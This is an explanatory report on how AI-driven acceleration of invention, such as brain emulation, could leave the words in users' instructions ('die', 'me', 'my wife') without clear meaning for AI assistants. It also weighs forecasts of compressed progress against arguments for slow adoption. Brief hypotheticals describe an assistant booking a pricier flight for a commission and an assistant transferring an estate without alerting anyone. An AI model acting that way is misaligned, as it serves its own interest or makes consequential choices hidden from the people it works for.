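# Faster technological change through AI, and the breakdown of concepts that AI assistants rely on

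## How new technology can leave a wish without a clear meaning

An AI assistant has to interpret the instructions a person gives it, and many instructions depend on ordinary words such as "me", "person", "alive" and "death". People learned to use these words in a world without brain copies or treatments that add decades to a healthy life. Some researchers expect AI to speed up science so much that such inventions arrive within years instead of generations. If they are right, assistants will be carrying out wishes worded for a world that has since changed. Others expect the change to take far longer, or to do little damage when it comes.

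Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "Keep me alive as long as you can, and when I die give everything to my wife." The assistant manages the user's money, medical appointments and legal papers, and for some years the instruction is clear. Then a clinic makes a working copy of the user's brain, called a whole brain emulation. This is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour and, on some views, its mind. The copy remembers the wedding and answers to the user's name. Two years later the user's heart stops, and the doctors cannot restart it.

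Whether the user has died depends on what "I" meant. If it meant the living body, the user has died and the wife should have the house and the savings. If the copy is the user, an assistant that hands over the estate takes away everything a living client owns, including the money that pays for the computer the client runs on. "My wife" is also unclear. She is a widow on one reading and still married on the other, and while the body and the copy both existed, each could have called her "my wife" based on the same memories. "Everything" is unclear too, because the copy might be the user or might be software that the user owned. The two halves of the instruction also now conflict. An emulation has no natural lifespan, so an assistant that counts it as "me" could keep obeying the first half indefinitely, and the wife would never inherit.

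An assistant can usually clear up an unclear instruction by finding out more. If the user kept a boat abroad, old emails may show whether "everything" included it. In this case, the assistant could know the minute the heart stopped, the state of every simulated neuron and every sentence the user ever wrote about dying, and still have no answer. In all the deaths the user had known, the body and the person's memories and character ended together, so the user never had to choose which of them "die" referred to. A user who always insisted that a person is a living human body has left the assistant an answer, and so has one who adopted a philosophical theory of personal identity that settles the question, but most people who make wills have done neither. Asking the user before the copying would help, though the reply would be a new decision rather than a report of what the words had meant all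 along. After the copying, the obvious one to ask is the copy, but it has a conflict of interest because it could lose the house.

This report calls the problem concept breakdown, which happens when applying a concept to a new case that matters yields no answer, or several conflicting answers. The definition covers only cases that matter, because people can leave mere curiosities undecided forever. The assistant has to decide this case because someone is waiting for the money.

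### Open texture

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the underlying weakness of ordinary concepts, which he called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a word that sorts things, such as "cat" or "dead", has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any fact about the object determines whether the word applies. Waismann's example was a creature in the next room that looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The way English speakers have used the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties.

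Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people's everyday use of them fluctuates, and a rule can remove that vagueness. In an example from Shapiro and Roberts, speakers could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. No rule can remove open texture, because whoever writes the rule would need to foresee where the next doubt will arise. The user's lawyer could have defined death in the will as the permanent stopping of the heart, which would have settled the case of the brain copy but failed for a client whose heart had been replaced with a pump.

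It is easier to predict where a concept will break if it depends on several things always going together. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom Shapiro and Roberts quote, gives the example of "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and, adoptive mothers and stepmothers aside, raised it. Reproductive medicine can divide these roles among different women, and Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother. "Die" in the running example is similar, because the body and the mind had always ended at the same time and nobody needed separate words for the two events.

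One objection comes from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. On their view, some words, such as "gold", refer to whatever hidden nature the familiar samples share, and science has to discover what else shares it. If "death" were such a word, the assistant would only have to wait for biologists to settle what counts as death. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, a botanist groups them with oranges, and neither is mistaken. Classifying someone as dead seems to serve different purposes too. A surgeon may need to decide whether to continue treatment, while a court may need to decide who owns a house, and a complete science of the brain could leave the court's question unanswered.

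A community can repair the word by ruling the new case in or out, letting the word take on two senses, or coining new terms, as English speakers did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Concept repair is the process by which people, professions and law settle how a broken concept applies, or replace it. Shapiro and Roberts call the remedy easy, and the options are indeed simple to list. But their point concerns language, and they don't estimate how long a society takes to agree on one of the options.

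### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, distinguish three ways that new technology can disrupt concepts, and say there may be others.

In a conceptual gap, people lack a concept for something new. Suppose that hospital staff lift a baby out of an artificial womb after forty weeks. "Giving birth" seems the wrong phrase, as Hopster et al. (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, observe, because giving birth involves two living beings and only one is present. (The standard historical case is the patient on a ventilator whose brain had stopped working, for whom doctors introduced the concept of brain death.)

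In a conceptual overlap, more than one concept or reading fits, and the choice between them has consequences. For example, a married person might exchange loving messages every night with a companion robot. If love depends on how a partner speaks and behaves, this may be a love affair, and perhaps adultery. If love requires real feelings and intentions on both sides, it is neither. Hopster and Löhr add that the makers of such robots would profit from the behavioural reading, so the dispute will probably spread beyond philosophers.

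A conceptual misalignment is harder to notice, because the old concept is easy to apply and the problem lies in the consequences of applying it. For example, a shop's chatbot might promise a customer a refund that the shop does not offer, and the manager might explain that the system "made its own decision". Everyone understands this explanation, but it moves the blame from the people who built and installed the chatbot to a program that nobody can hold to account. Hopster and Löhr take their version of this case from a 2023 dispute, in which critics of an open letter on pausing AI development objected that its language attributed agency to AI systems and so drew attention away from their builders.

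The death of the copied user could count as a gap or as an overlap. One observer will say that there is no word for someone whose body has died and whose emulation is running, while another will say that "alive" and "dead" both fit. Hopster et al. expect such disagreements, but they matter little to the assistant because gaps and overlaps are both concept breakdown. A misalignment is not strictly concept breakdown, because the concept does give a single answer, but it may be more dangerous for an assistant. Suppose that the assistant takes "when I die" to mean "when a doctor signs the death certificate", receives the certificate and transfers the estate within the hour. It may have done what the user would have dreaded most, without noticing a problem or alerting anyone.

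Hopster et al. also observe that concepts break down in clusters. In this example, if the meaning of "die" becomes unclear, so do the meanings of "widow", "estate" and "marriage". They add that which concepts break down depends on the ones people start with. A robot that seems half alive is much less of a shock in a community that already ascribes agency to artefacts. The same invention could therefore make one user's instruction unclear without affecting another's, even if both used the same words.

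A concept has broken down when it no longer does the job people use it for. Uncertainty about whether the concept applies is neither enough for a breakdown nor necessary for one. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light, and for a time nobody knew whether they really did. The cause was a badly attached fibre-optic cable, so the physicists had been missing a fact, and the concept "faster than light" still worked. In the early 1990s, by contrast, the accepted definition of a planet required an orbit around the Sun. Astronomers were therefore sure that bodies circling other stars were not planets, but they still needed a new word. In the user's instruction, the job of "die" is to fix the moment at which the property changes hands, and after the copying it no longer fixes one. That would be true even if the assistant felt no hesitation,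 and an assistant that does hesitate may only be missing a fact, as the physicists were.

### Why trying to do what the user wants is not enough

Much research on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system is trying to do what the person it serves wants. This depends on the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is still intent-aligned, but one that books a more expensive flight because the airline pays it a commission is not. When it is unclear what the user wants, an intent-aligned assistant will also try to find out, weighing the value of an answer against the annoyance of being asked.

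Suppose the assistant in the example is perfectly intent-aligned. It wants nothing for itself and would gladly do whatever the user meant. It still has to decide whether the user has died, and good motives are not enough to settle that question. It also can't avoid deciding, because leaving the estate where it is means treating the user as alive.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, compares the difficulty to one in machine learning, where a system trained on one range of cases can behave unpredictably outside it. People's intuitions and habits likewise guide them in the cases where they learned a concept, but stop guiding them in cases that are too different. In his view, much of philosophy consists of deciding how to apply concepts to unfamiliar cases, and even AI systems that merely follow instructions will have to do a good deal of it. He suspects that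 there is often no objectively correct way to do this. People still care that it is done in their own way, which may be complicated and peculiar to them, and which they could not write down if asked.

Two equally loyal assistants could then read the same user's emails and reach opposite conclusions about the house, without either making an identifiable error. Carlsmith expects very capable systems to be able to work out how humans would extend a concept, and thinks getting them to extend it that way will be harder. That seems right when there is a particular way humans would extend the concept. There may not be one yet for the copied user, since the wife, the copy and a judge might each extend "die" differently even after long and honest reflection.

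### The argument in five premises

This would not be urgent if such inventions came generations apart. The claim that assistants will face concept breakdown early and often depends on a chain of five premises.

1. AI multiplies research. AI research effort, meaning the research-relevant thinking done by all AI systems and measured in equivalent human researchers, grows far beyond what human scientists can supply.
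2. Research becomes inventions quickly. The result is compression: technological change that would have taken decades at the earlier pace arrives within a few years.
3. Some of these inventions break concepts that people use in their instructions, as a working copy of a brain would break "me" and "die".
4. Assistants meet the inventions soon afterwards, because the people they serve start to use them.
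5. Concept repair is slower, so the assistants have to act before users, professions and courts have settled what the words now mean.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They think it likely that advanced AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and they argue that human thought and political institutions will not speed up to match. One hard question they foresee is what would count as death for a digital being that can branch into diverging copies and be restored from a stored version. They are concerned with how whole societies will cope with such decisions, so applying their work to one assistant with one user's instruction requires the fourth premise, about how soon inventions reach the people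 whom assistants serve.

The link between the second and third premises is also weaker than it may seem. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe average progress across all fields, and they expect mathematics and computer science to move faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A century's worth of average progress could therefore include little progress in brain scanning or the biology of ageing. This worry applies less to software that imitates a particular person.

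Critics of this argument reject different premises. Some economists reject the second. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy, including the production of new ideas, as a set of tasks that are all essential. A task that nobody can skip or replace is a weak link, and it limits the output of the whole process however fast the other tasks become. In their simulations, automation speeds up growth, but slowly, even when machines perform most of the tasks. Other critics reject the same premise on the more practical ground that some experiments, such as drug trials in humans, are slow.

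Others accept that the inventions will come but deny the fourth premise. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path of a technology into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. The last two belong to diffusion, the spread of an invention from its early users into wide use. Adaptation means reorganising work, law and institutions around a technology already in use. Narayanan says that "adoption happens at human speed", however fast laboratories move. People who expect regulators to hold back brain copying or untested life-extending drugs deny the same premise.

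The remaining critics can grant all five premises and still deny that early breakdown would do much harm. Carlsmith gives two of their reasons, that the features that make a case hard to classify often make it matter less, and that an assistant in doubt can often ask. On that view, the assistant in the example should leave the estate alone and ask the wife, the copy and a court. The wife would wait longer for the house, but a later ruling could undo anything the assistant had done. Carlsmith also thinks, however, that AI systems could do lasting damage by wrongly extending some concepts, above all "manipulation".

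## The case that AI would bring decades of inventions within years

The most detailed argument for compression is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast the world's research effort would grow once AI systems could do researchers' thinking for them. They then use a standard economic growth model to work out how much technology the extra effort would produce. They define a century of progress as what the next hundred years would bring if technology kept improving at about the rate of the last hundred, which produced penicillin, the atomic bomb, the digital computer and the discovery of DNA's structure.

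### Why research effort would jump

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. It can't grow much faster for long, because it depends on how many people become researchers, and the world's population grows by only about 1% a year. AI research effort depends on chips and software instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running finished models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that running a model of a given quality becomes about ten times cheaper each year. In late 2022, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments). Less than three years later, a somewhat better model cost about four cents. With 2.5 times the computing power and a tenth of the cost per copy, developers could run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before.

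The paper gets its most striking ratio, 600, by dividing the 2,400% growth in AI research effort by the 4% growth in human research effort. Doubling times may show the gap more clearly. At these rates, AI research effort doubles in under three months and human research effort in about eighteen years.

As long as AI systems do only a small part of the world's research, their growth hardly affects the total. Suppose they do the work of 100,000 researchers, alongside ten million human ones, and that this amount grows 25-fold each year. After one year they do the work of 2.5 million researchers, and total effort has risen by about a quarter. After another year they do the work of 62.5 million, and total effort is more than five times what it was a year earlier. So the argument implies a sudden change around the time AI effort matches human effort, even if the trend in AI stays smooth.

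The 25-fold figure includes only the gain from running more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is too low, because developers could use the same gains to run fewer but smarter models, and in some fields the best researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. But the figure also depends on the assumptions that a constant share of the chips goes to research and that doubling the number of copies doubles the research done. They acknowledge that the second assumption is debatable.

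### How much effort a century in a decade requires

More research does not bring proportionally more technology. Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from the same labour and equipment, and let R be total research effort. In the model,

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

where α is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ describes diminishing returns to parallel work. If ten laboratories look for the same drug, some of them will run the same failed experiment. With λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = ¾, so a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about thirtyfold.

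The exponent β describes diminishing returns to past progress, since researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The paper cites an estimate that the world's effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. This corresponds to a β of 2.4, which means that each time the level of technology doubles, the world needs about nine times as many researchers to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

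To find how much research effort a century of progress in a decade requires, we can multiply both sides of the equation by A^β. This shows that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to R^λ, so A^β is in effect a running total of all past research, with each year's effort reduced to account for duplication.

Suppose effort has grown at a rate n for a long time, so that the running total grows at the rate λn. If today's total is 1, then after a hundred more years at the old pace it will be e^(100λn).

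Now suppose that from today effort grows at a faster rate m. Research currently adds to the total at a rate of λn a year, and t years from now it will add λn × e^(λmt) a year. Summing these additions over ten years gives (n/m)(e^(10λm) − 1). For the decade to produce a century's progress, today's total plus the additions must equal the total that the old pace would have reached:

1 + (n/m)(e^(10λm) − 1) = e^(100λn)

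The exponent β drops out because the slow and fast routes both end at the same level of technology, so ideas become harder to find by the same amount on each.

With n = 0.04 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is about 55, so the world has to accumulate 55 times as much research as it has done so far. The equation then gives m ≈ 0.68, which means effort has to nearly double every year and ends the decade about 900 times higher than it began.

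MacAskill and Moorhouse give a lower figure, "a factor of 600 or more", although their λ of ¾ should require a larger rise, of about 2,700-fold according to the equation. Their figure is lower because the calculation in their notes uses a shortcut, in which effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day and then grows by 40% a year. The jump makes progress ten times faster at once, because 21.5^¾ is about 10. Ten years of growth then multiplies effort by about 29 (1.4^10), for a total rise of about 620-fold. Effort that arrives on the first day has the whole decade to produce results, so a smaller total rise is enough.

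They add that without the jump, effort would have to grow by around 100% a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade. Both figures slightly understate the effort needed. In the equation above, the 620-fold path yields about ninety years of progress rather than a hundred, and doubling effort every year takes about eleven years rather than ten to yield a hundred. Neither gap is large enough to undermine the argument, though the value of λ could.

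| λ | Yearly growth in effort for a century in a decade | Total rise over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | about 900-fold |
| ¾ | 121% | about 2,700-fold |
| ½ | 177% | about 27,000-fold |
| ¼ | 463% | about 32 million-fold |

Economists have trouble measuring λ because, in historical data, the waste from duplicated work looks much like the growing difficulty of new ideas. The paper's notes cite some evidence that λ is above ½. They also cite a study by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent waste to a fall in the average ability of researchers as the profession grew, since the most able people tend to become researchers first. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI researchers.

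λ may fall as more researchers are added. The first thousand extra researchers can take on work that splits up easily, but the ten-millionth may have nothing useful to do until someone else gets a result. A note that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell models this by letting progress depend on the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes technology grow at about thirteen times its usual rate of 1.5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also become harder to find. The case looks weaker still if effort rises steadily, because growth reaches the thirteenfold rate only at the end of the decade. The average speed-up is then about sevenfold, which would produce about seventy years of progress in ten even if new ideas never became harder to find.

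### How much effort AI would supply

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two scenarios for the decade after AI research effort draws level with human research effort.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training new models | no growth | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
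| AI research effort | 10 million-fold (5-fold a year) | 100 trillion-fold (25-fold a year) |

In the conservative scenario, power shortages have already stopped training runs from getting bigger, and the other two trends are slower than in 2025. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would grow enough for more than 300 years of technological progress in the decade. The equation above gives about 280 years.

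The aggressive scenario relies on a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems then improve it further. Such a loop can fizzle out. The photocopier sped up office work at Xerox, including photocopier design, but no explosion in photocopier technology followed. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling research effort at least doubles the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This objection mostly affects the aggressive scenario, because the conservative one has no feedback loop.

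So far the model treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories, equipment and slow experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This roughly matches a calculation in their notes, which assumes that thinking contributes 70% of research and that physical inputs contribute 30% and don't grow. If effort grows gradually instead of jumping at the start, the same assumptions require an increase of about 80,000-fold, which is still less than a hundredth of the increase in the conservative scenario. But the calculation also assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists who believe that research has weak links reject that assumption.

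The paper gives two different figures for its conservative estimate of the rise in AI research effort. The table of scenarios gives a ten-million-fold rise, but the conclusion of the same argument gives a "ten billion-fold" rise under what appear to be the same conditions. Ten million is the safer figure to use because it matches the product of the table's rows. It is still a thousand times the 10,000-fold requirement, so the conclusion holds. The conclusion would fail only if λ were below about 0.27 with no allowance for experiments, or below about a third with the tenfold allowance.

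MacAskill and Moorhouse also say, correctly, that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. But that growth would not produce a century of progress in a decade. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, and at that rate, with λ = ¾, the decade would bring roughly nineteen years of progress.

### What has changed since March 2025

MacAskill and Moorhouse published their estimates in March 2025, and several of the trends have since sped up. They reported that the length of machine-learning tasks AI systems could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human, was doubling about every seven months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time for coding tasks at four to four and a half months. The supply of chips has also grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse's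 figure of 2.5-fold a year. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the world's AI computing capacity rose by a factor of 1,000 between the start of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, or nearly fivefold a year. If the share used for running models stayed the same, AI research effort could have been growing about 50-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there in 2026. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute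 as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The scores come from Anthropic's own index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

METR's figures also allow a rough check on λ. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Taken at face value, a twelvefold rise in effort and a 1.7-fold rise in speed imply a λ of about 0.2, which is too low for even the conservative scenario to hold. There are good reasons to doubt this estimate. People probably overestimate how much their tools help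 them, and the twelvefold figure is for the newest model, while the 1.9-fold figure is an average over a year. AI research also depends on the number of chips available for experiments, which cleverer assistants don't increase. But the limit on chips is itself an example of thinking growing faster than the other things that research needs.

Other evidence from inside the companies is less favourable to the fast forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used OpenAI data on the tasks its AI systems complete in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task they could finish four times out of five grew much more slowly than expected from the benchmark trend. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. Everyday use may therefore lag well behind the trends in the model.

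### When the clock would start

The compressed decade would begin soon after research parity, the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all of the thinking in research. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and fairly likely within "the coming years". They allowed for a few more years before the extra research led to new technology.

Most forecasts from late 2026 concern an earlier milestone, when AI matches the best human AI researchers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

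Much of this change came from watching AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving a given statement is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which training recipe works and care little about theory. Trying many recipes and combining ideas from neighbouring fields resembles what AI systems already do well in mathematics.

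The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in the same month, largely because of METR's findings. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below half and warns against treating that year as the baseline. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

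Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gives a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about the software feedback loop. Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep improving themselves through many orders of magnitude, and considers the existing evidence too weak for high confidence. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, is sceptical for a different reason. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects that models will become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, and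 that this will make experiments much easier to run without making the models dramatically different in kind.

The disagreement between Patel and Erdil matters less for the instruction in the brain-copy example than it may seem. If AI matches experts in every field by 2030, the compressed decade could run through the 2030s, and if that happens in 2040, it could run through the 2040s. A user who made a will at 40 in 2026 would be 54 at the end of the first period and 64 at the end of the second, and could well be alive for both. Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop also don't rule out compression, since the conservative scenario doesn't depend on one. Lambert's view is a stronger objection, because AI that excels only at engineering might never reach parity across research as a whole.

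All of these dates would slip if AI companies or governments chose to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse make their conclusion conditional on no collective agreement to slow down, and by November 2026 that condition was in some doubt. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported the call.

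### Fifty to a hundred years of biology

The model describes average progress, which could come mostly from mathematics and software. Brain copying and longer lives would depend on biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The count starts when powerful AI exists, and in early 2026 Amodei thought that was only a few years away.

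Amodei's forecast and the century in a decade both amount to a speed-up of about ten times, but they support each other less than that suggests. The century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would be complete even if medicine had not advanced at all. Amodei's forecast is therefore a stronger claim about the inventions most likely to break words such as "die", and the growth model gives it little direct support. Amodei also sees a limit to the speed-up. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

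### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while people and their institutions mostly do not, which they call asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up tenfold, including thought, conversation and court hearings, the same history would happen sooner. To show the effect of the asymmetry, they imagine that the technological change of 1925 to 2025 had happened on schedule, but that everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had a tenth of the time to think about the same bombs, computers and contraceptives.

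They also imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, the decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

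Faster research would not by itself shorten the waiting periods that institutions require. In 2020, an American advisory committee met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is a rule that such meetings must be announced at least fifteen days in advance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think asymmetric acceleration turns issues that sound like science fiction into practical ones. An invention that would have arrived in the 2110s, long after today's lawyers and legislators had died, could arrive while they are still working. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the legal status of digital beings as one example. At the old pace, people could leave that question to their great-grandchildren, who would know much more about the technology.

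The pressure would also rise during the decade. In the version of the model with λ = 1, the first five years bring roughly 25 years of progress and the last five bring roughly 75. Suppose a court takes five years to decide whether the copied user is dead. About a generation's worth of inventions would arrive before the judgment if the case opened at the start of the decade, and a lifetime's worth if it opened halfway through. Some of these later inventions might change what the court had to decide. For instance, the copy might have merged with another copy, or a surgeon might have found a way to restart the original brain.

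AI could speed up some of this work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very capable AI advisers might help people make better decisions. An assistant could draft twenty definitions of death in an afternoon and list the consequences of each for the house and the marriage. The wife, the copy and the judge would still need time to read them and agree on one.

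## The case that adoption and regulation would keep their old pace

A century's worth of research in ten years would change few lives within those ten years if people adopted the results as slowly as they adopted earlier inventions. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that adoption would be that slow. They call AI "normal technology", meaning that people should expect it to behave like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They still expect its effects to be large. Narayanan compares them to those of the industrial revolution, but he expects them to take decades.

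### Four stages and their speed limits

The current version of the view appears in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote Narayanan gave to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July 2026. The view still rests on the four stages from methods to adaptation. Slides for an earlier talk by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage.

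| Stage | Example from software | How researchers measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Herding, as researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
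| Adaptation | Software made to measure for each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Poor reliability is the main obstacle to turning a method into a product. Suppose two AI agents each score 70% on a benchmark. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a bank can give it those tasks and keep the rest for its staff. The other fails unpredictably three times in ten, whatever the task, so the bank can't let it do anything important unsupervised. Benchmarks usually miss this difference, but Narayanan's team measured it in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

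Early users then have to learn what a product is good for. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, the company disclosed that under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and under 7% of its paying users used them on a given day, according to O'Reilly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "deployment is not diffusion" in a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but very few of them may use it.

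Adaptation takes longest, and Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and kept the rest, but they did not get the savings they hoped for. Electricity's real advantage was that it could power a machine wherever it stood, so owners could place machines in the order of the work, along an assembly line. This required them to rearrange the whole factory and change how they trained, hired and fired workers. These changes, and the new labour laws that legislators had to write, took 40 years.

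Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software engineering, which took up AI agents early. Even before AI, writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is finding out what customers need and checking, installing and taking responsibility for the result, and AI has not shortened it. Some kinds of adaptation also require many parties to agree, which makes their timing hard to predict. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

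### The exception for self-improving AI

In 2025 Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement, the kind of feedback loop in the aggressive scenario, would be no exception to these patterns. The 2026 keynote more cautiously presents the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 guide had already conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived.

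Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would transform the economy by itself. Most of the obstacles he lists are outside the laboratory, and a better model does not remove them: old computer systems, the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers, clinical trials, and regulations that forbid some uses. He also expects self-improvement to work best where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and to do much less for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. This second doubt looks weaker than it did in July, because an AI model solved a Millennium Prize problem that autumn. The result doesn't refute him, though, since a computer can check a proof.

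The exception matters here because the compression argument depends on research parity, which would be a discontinuity by most standards, with or without a feedback loop. That makes the 40 years of electrification weaker evidence about what would follow. Anyone who cites them against compression needs another reason to think the old obstacles would survive. There is a fairly good one for obstacles outside the laboratory, since a court that must hear both sides, for example, would still have to do so.

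### The record of self-driving cars

Narayanan gives self-driving cars as an example of a technology that took decades because its developers had to learn by doing. They needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but couldn't put many cars on those roads until the cars were safe.

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Fifteen years later, in May 2024, Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. That rose to more than 500,000 by early 2026, and Waymo now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Competitors are also growing. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November.

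Even so, few people's travel has changed. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counts 1.53 million Waymo rides in California in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. That is still one ride a day for roughly every 750 residents. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their third-quarter miles without a passenger, and remote staff helped a car about four times for every hundred rides.

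Regulators and accidents have also interrupted the growth. In May, Waymo recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after several cars drove into active construction zones, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports.

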